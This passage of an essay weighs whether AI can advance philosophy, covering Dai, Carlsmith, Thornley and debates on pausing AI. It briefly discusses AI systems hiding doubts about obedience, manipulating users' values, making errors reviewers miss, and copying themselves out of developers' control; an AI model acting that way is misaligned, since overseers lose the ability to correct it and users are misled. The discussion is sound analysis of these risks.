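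Splitting a question into smaller ones may also lose some insights. A philosopher might change her mind about Newcomb's problem after noticing a connection with free will or causation, but a copy that sees only one small question would miss that connection. If Williamson is right that philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people, the loss may be modest.

Errors can also build up. If an answer depends on 20 smaller answers, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Asking more copies reduces random errors. Three independent copies that are each right 80% of the time will produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time.

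Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about handing safety research over to AI, warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than people's. It argues that existing oversight methods, including debate, may fail because they have no good way of combining correlated evidence. Irving says that a systematic human bias, such as eagerness to believe that new safety schemes will work, can spoil the full computation before anyone tries to speed it up.

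### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a similar process for philosophy, the "escalating ladder". It relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Most readers can tell that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last half-century, was very good, though they could not have written his books. Philosophers would grade AI systems, and developers would use the grades to train systems somewhat better than the graders. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. Graders would judge the quality of the reasoning, not the conclusion. Developers could also run several ladders at once and trust the answers they converged on.

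The ladder could speed philosophy up more than ordinary debate or amplification, because human reading time would limit only the first step. But it would work only if each generation could judge the next. Bentham's Bulldog admits that recognizing good philosophy might, at some level, stop being easier than producing it, and that the ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. In that case, better reasoning would never bring the two to agree. On Newcomb's problem, the ladder might produce excellent defenders of both choices. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed the blogger for Forethought, doubts that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

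A more specific reason for doubt is that training pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. On a ladder, the system that has learned to make those mistakes becomes the next reviewer. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, Claude was lenient towards its own counterexamples, which suggests that the problem could start on the first AI-graded step. Convergence between ladders would be weak evidence if their models had learned from the same text.

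### Imitation

To train a model by imitation, a developer has it predict each next word in human writing and adjusts it when it predicts badly. Language models start out this way. A perfect imitator of today's philosophers would, like them, defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem slightly more often than taking one. It could write a century's worth of papers on the problem in a week without bringing the two camps closer to agreement. In mathematics, by contrast, developers can train a model beyond its human examples because its answers can be checked.

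In his 2019 post Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state that changes how a person does the other two. Proposing ideas is harder for a model to learn than evaluating them, because there are too few examples. The hidden state may be impossible to learn, because nobody can observe it. A philosopher's papers may show that she switched from two boxes to one in Newcomb's problem, but not everything that changed in her mind in between. Dai finds it tempting to think that a model could learn to evaluate arguments without too much difficulty, and that developers could then search for the ones it rates highest. He sees some chance that this would work out well, but he does not see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the rest of philosophical reasoning would not end in disaster.

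Language models readily propose arguments, some of them good. Evaluating arguments was supposed to be the easy part, but models have been weak at it in the tests with counterexamples and objections, though newer ones are improving quickly. Poor evaluation also makes the search risky, since the arguments that score highest may be the ones that benefit most from the evaluator's mistakes.

Dai's point about the hidden state has held up better. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works on a problem, so an argument affects its later thinking only while the text remains in its context, unless someone saves notes or trains it again. Amplification has the same limitation, because each copy answers its small question and keeps no memory of it.

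A commenter under Dai's post suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and gaining confidence in them if they kept agreeing with one another and with human reasoning not used to build them. Dai replied that there could be entire classes of philosophical problems nobody has noticed yet. The models might fail on all of them, and nobody would know to test for it.

### Choosing methods by their record elsewhere

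Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, has a plan that doesn't require anyone to grade philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog reports it, developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general principles. Developers would test them all on verifiable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the best performers the philosophical questions. They could also combine several top performers' answers to reduce the influence of any one system's peculiarities. Scientific progress would help philosophy catch up, since every new result would be another test of the methods.

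Newcomb's problem is a hard case for the plan. Evidential and causal reasoners would forecast the same winnings for each kind of player, so a forecasting test would not tell them apart. A test that let them play for money would beg the question against the causal side. The plan could still help if the best forecasters shared some broader habit relevant to the dispute, such as distrust of intuitions about strange cases.

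Bentham's Bulldog considers this about as promising as any plan for AI philosophy, but concedes that verifiable and unverifiable questions may need different methods. Science might mostly require finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions. Two systems could then be equally good at physics but disagree about whether an insect's pain matters, and people couldn't use their record in physics to decide which one to believe.

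## Whether philosophy can be left until after safe AI is built

A lag in philosophy does no lasting harm if people can catch up before they need the answers. In the hypothetical case where AI makes technology progress 10 times faster and philosophy 2 times faster, philosophy falls 80 years behind in a decade. If technology then stood still, philosophers working at double pace would need 40 years to catch up, and they might not have that long.

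### Five routes to a good future

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, a LessWrong post from February 2019, Dai argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He at first thought of three ways for AI to go well in this respect, assuming everything else about AI went well. Other people suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic. Each of the five requires philosophy to progress at a different speed.

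1. People solve all the important philosophical problems beforehand and program the answers into AI. Philosophers would have to finish before AI developers do.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into AI. Only one problem has to beat the deadline, and AI then works on the rest at its own speed.
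3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or developers use simulations of people to do the philosophy. Philosophy can be far behind when AI arrives, but AI has to pick up this skill about as early as the skills that drive technology.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before anyone colonises space. A long reflection follows, in which people delay irreversible choices and spend thousands or even millions of years on the main ethical questions, perhaps with AI's help. Philosophers can take as long as they need, because technology is standing still.
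5. Developers build corrigible AI, which accepts correction and leaves its overseers in charge. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AI systems keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have the answers. Philosophy can lag for a long time, provided that enough users care and that ignorance causes no disaster meanwhile.

Dai thinks competition, the difficulty of coordinating and people's weaknesses make it hard to complete any of these without something going wrong, though he doesn't say that any of them is impossible.

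Solving every philosophical question before building safe AI looks like the least realistic option. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who moved into AI safety, considered working on the questions in Dai's 2019 list and decided against it. He estimated that a researcher would have to study at least ten papers on each question and then probably write a book, and that other philosophers would still not be convinced. Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics, and few philosophers agree with him. In population ethics, proofs show that every possible answer has some unpleasant implication, so philosophers have to choose which implication to accept.

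### Help from corrigible AI

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was more hopeful than Dai about relying on corrigible AI. He expected such systems, working for careful overseers, to help people solve the philosophical problems in time.

Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so AI that is weak in philosophy may not be much help with it. He also feared that users' values would be corrupted while they waited. An assistant might follow every instruction and still feed its user one agreeable argument after another, until the user held values they would once have rejected. The user might then see nothing to correct. Shah expects AI to help before anyone makes a permanent mistake, but Dai sees no good reason to count on that.

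Dai has since raised a worse possibility, that philosophy might progress more slowly with AI than without it, in which case standing still would not help. This could happen if AI gets better at producing plausible arguments, and at persuading people that their bad ideas are good, than at finding the truth.

Thornley gave a more detailed version of Shah's hope on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. He expects aligned AI to be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views that it would try to act on. It would answer a question by listing all the possible views, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. He thinks this would be "a huge boost to philosophical progress", because a human philosopher can spend a lifetime filling in one small part of such a list, and later philosophers can't be sure that even that part is free of errors.

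On Newcomb's problem, such a map would set out every argument for taking one box and for taking two, but somebody would still have to choose. Dai replied to Thornley that philosophers who have read the same arguments often reach opposite conclusions, and that the map grows exponentially. If every argument gets three replies, the tenth step alone has 3¹⁰ replies, or about 59,000. Reading each of those for ten minutes would take one person nearly five working years. An assistant could pick out the important branches, but that takes judgement. Dai also expects many people to be tempted to let AI draw the conclusions, especially if new technology keeps raising urgent questions.

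Thornley himself has found language models "really surprisingly bad" at formal philosophy, even at inventing proofs and following arguments, where their skill in mathematics ought to help. Such impressions quickly go out of date. If models do become good at drawing the map, their work should remove some errors and repetition, which would save philosophers time even if it settled no philosophical questions.

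Another difficulty, which Dai raises in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, is that training an AI system to be completely sure that it should serve its users could damage its philosophical reasoning. Nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher, human or AI, should be uncertain about this. On some views worth taking seriously, obeying people is sometimes wrong. If there is an objective morality, for example, an AI system might have a duty to follow it even when its users do not. A system trained this way might adopt whatever theory of ethics makes obedience unproblematic, or it might keep its doubts and hide them.

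A commenter suggested dividing the work among three systems. One would do philosophical research without thinking of itself as an agent, another would use that research to plan on behalf of people or institutions, and a third would follow instructions. This seems a good answer to the conflict, at least if developers can keep the systems apart, but it wouldn't make the research system good at philosophy. Philosophical uncertainty also need not lead to disobedience, since people keep promises without first settling whether morality is objective.

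### Taking the next few steps

Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably requires right answers about consciousness, decision theory and the nature of ethics. But he denies that people need those answers now, or even a procedure they are confident will produce them. He writes that "We need to take the next few steps well", even though we don't know where they will lead. He thinks humanity has always been in this situation.

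He points out that most philosophical mistakes are not permanent. People disagree about whether a fetus is a person and about what counts as dishonest, and society keeps functioning. The worst things an AI system might do, such as killing everyone or copying itself out of its developers' control, are also easy to classify as bad without advanced philosophy. He therefore suggests that developers start with AI systems that don't go rogue and use them on tasks that need little philosophical subtlety. Developers would then use those systems to work out how to handle subtler questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space.

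He makes an exception for manipulation, which he thinks cannot wait. Almost any advanced system that helps with the research will be able to manipulate the people it works for. There often won't be time to ask them what they would object to, and even when there is, asking may itself manipulate them. Suppose the system can predict that its users will approve a plan if it describes the plan one way and reject it if it uses another description. Asking them won't reveal what they really want, because the system's choice of description will determine their answer.

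This large exception covers the assistants that the plan to wait depends on, and is much the same as Dai's fear that users' values will be corrupted. Carlsmith also lists honesty, and how AI systems should reason in conflicts and negotiations, as cases that may matter early. He can still reply to Dai that developers need to solve only these few problems, and only well enough for the systems they have, which is far less than solving metaphilosophy. Nobody has yet shown how to solve the manipulation problem even that well. One commenter thought that a world in which AI systems faced such dilemmas would be absurdly dangerous, and asked whether Carlsmith considered a pause in AI development ideal but impossible.

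### Pausing until AI is good at philosophy

In 2026 Dai argued for pausing AI development immediately. He would end this first pause only when people know how to build aligned AI that is competent in philosophy and in strategy, by which he mainly means planning at the highest level. During the pause, people could work on metaphilosophy and enhance human intelligence. If they pause later, he argues, they may already have AI that speeds up mathematics, coding and manipulation much more than the fields they need.

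Wei Dai thinks at least one of the major risks other than an AI takeover probably cannot be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. For example, treating AI systems well may require understanding consciousness.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, would rather have an international pause in two years than one today. He tentatively thinks a pause would do much more good, plausibly ten times as much, once AI is capable enough to help with the problems. This depends on whether AI will lag in philosophy, which is the point in dispute. If it does, AI in two years will mostly help with other things. But Dai has conceded that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, since scientists have to wait for experiments.

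People also disagree about whether AI development could be paused more than once. If governments will agree to only one pause, they should save it for when it would do the most good. Dai asks why there should be only one, since an early pause would create institutions and a precedent for later ones. But if developers had paused soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and achieved nothing useful, people might have been less willing to pause again.

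How long a pause has to be depends partly on how many problems people must solve. Dai illustrated this with a formula. Suppose the chance of solving one problem after a pause of *x* years is

1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10).

That gives 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and about 88% after twenty, so the second decade adds only half as much as the first. If a good future requires solving four such problems, all independent, the chance is the fourth power of the same formula: about 6% with no pause, 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty. The second decade then adds slightly more than the first, and a six-week pause would add only about 0.2 percentage points. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why someone with a long list of unsolved problems would ask for a pause of decades.

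A long pause may be technically possible. Justin Weinberg (2026), in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, describes a plan from a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and gradually replace existing ones with chips that can only run approved models. The group concludes that a pause of at least ten years is feasible, provided that world leaders would want to pause if they were confident that others were pausing too or that they would detect cheating in time. Leaders may not want to pause even then, and Dai thinks philosophy may need more than ten years.

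### Whether more philosophy would help

A pause to improve philosophy makes sense only if better philosophy does more good than harm. One critic, arguing with Dai on LessWrong, was not sure that it does, because intellectuals have often been the keenest to commit to detailed systems of values, such as communism, while most people took the same ideas less seriously. The critic compared philosophy to technology for redirecting asteroids, which could save the Earth from an impact or cause one. Broad rules such as defending democracy and free speech might protect the future with less risk.

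Dai answered that the damage came from careless philosophy. He credited careful philosophy with teaching many AI researchers about moral uncertainty, which he said is why people rarely propose building the one true morality into AI. The critic thought this answer relied too heavily on the word "careful", since even leading writers on LessWrong had not been careful enough about AI. The objection is fair, because a society that sets out to do more philosophy will get both kinds, and people may not be able to tell them apart until later.

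Dai has his own list of dangers. A misaligned AI system could use a better decision theory to gain power. Overconfident researchers could spread a flawed account of metaphilosophy. People might discover that useful beliefs, such as the equal moral worth of everyone, have weak justifications, and drop them before finding better ones. Reflection might change people's values without bringing them closer to the truth. One reader found all of these concerns very weak. Dai still thinks the work is worth doing if done carefully, but he has become less certain that the people it attracts will be careful.

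The best answer to these worries may be to keep thinking separate from acting. Most of the harms come from people who act on a conclusion too soon. A long reflection would postpone those actions, but it would not protect against a misaligned system that had learned better decision theory.

Another critic accepts that some work on metaphilosophy is worthwhile but thinks Dai defines the problem far too broadly. If solving it means finding a guaranteed method for every philosophical question, there may be no solution, and its absence could then justify any policy, whatever its downsides. The critic would settle for securing 80% or 90% of the future's possible value, which philosophy and politics together might achieve through bargains between people who still disagree about ethics. That would be much easier than securing all of it.

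A defender of Dai's approach replied that somebody should work on the possibility that everyone's current plans rest on a mistake, and that narrowing the question too early leads back to those same plans. Another commenter argued that the work is urgent even if there is no single right way to do philosophy, because people would then have to decide which ways they endorse before delegating the job to AI. AI could not discover the answer for them. These are good reasons to pay some researchers to study metaphilosophy now. They are much weaker reasons to stop AI development for decades, which would also delay any benefits of AI in medicine and elsewhere. To justify such a pause, Dai needs to show that particular mistakes are likely, that people could not undo them, and that a pause would give philosophers a good chance of preventing them.
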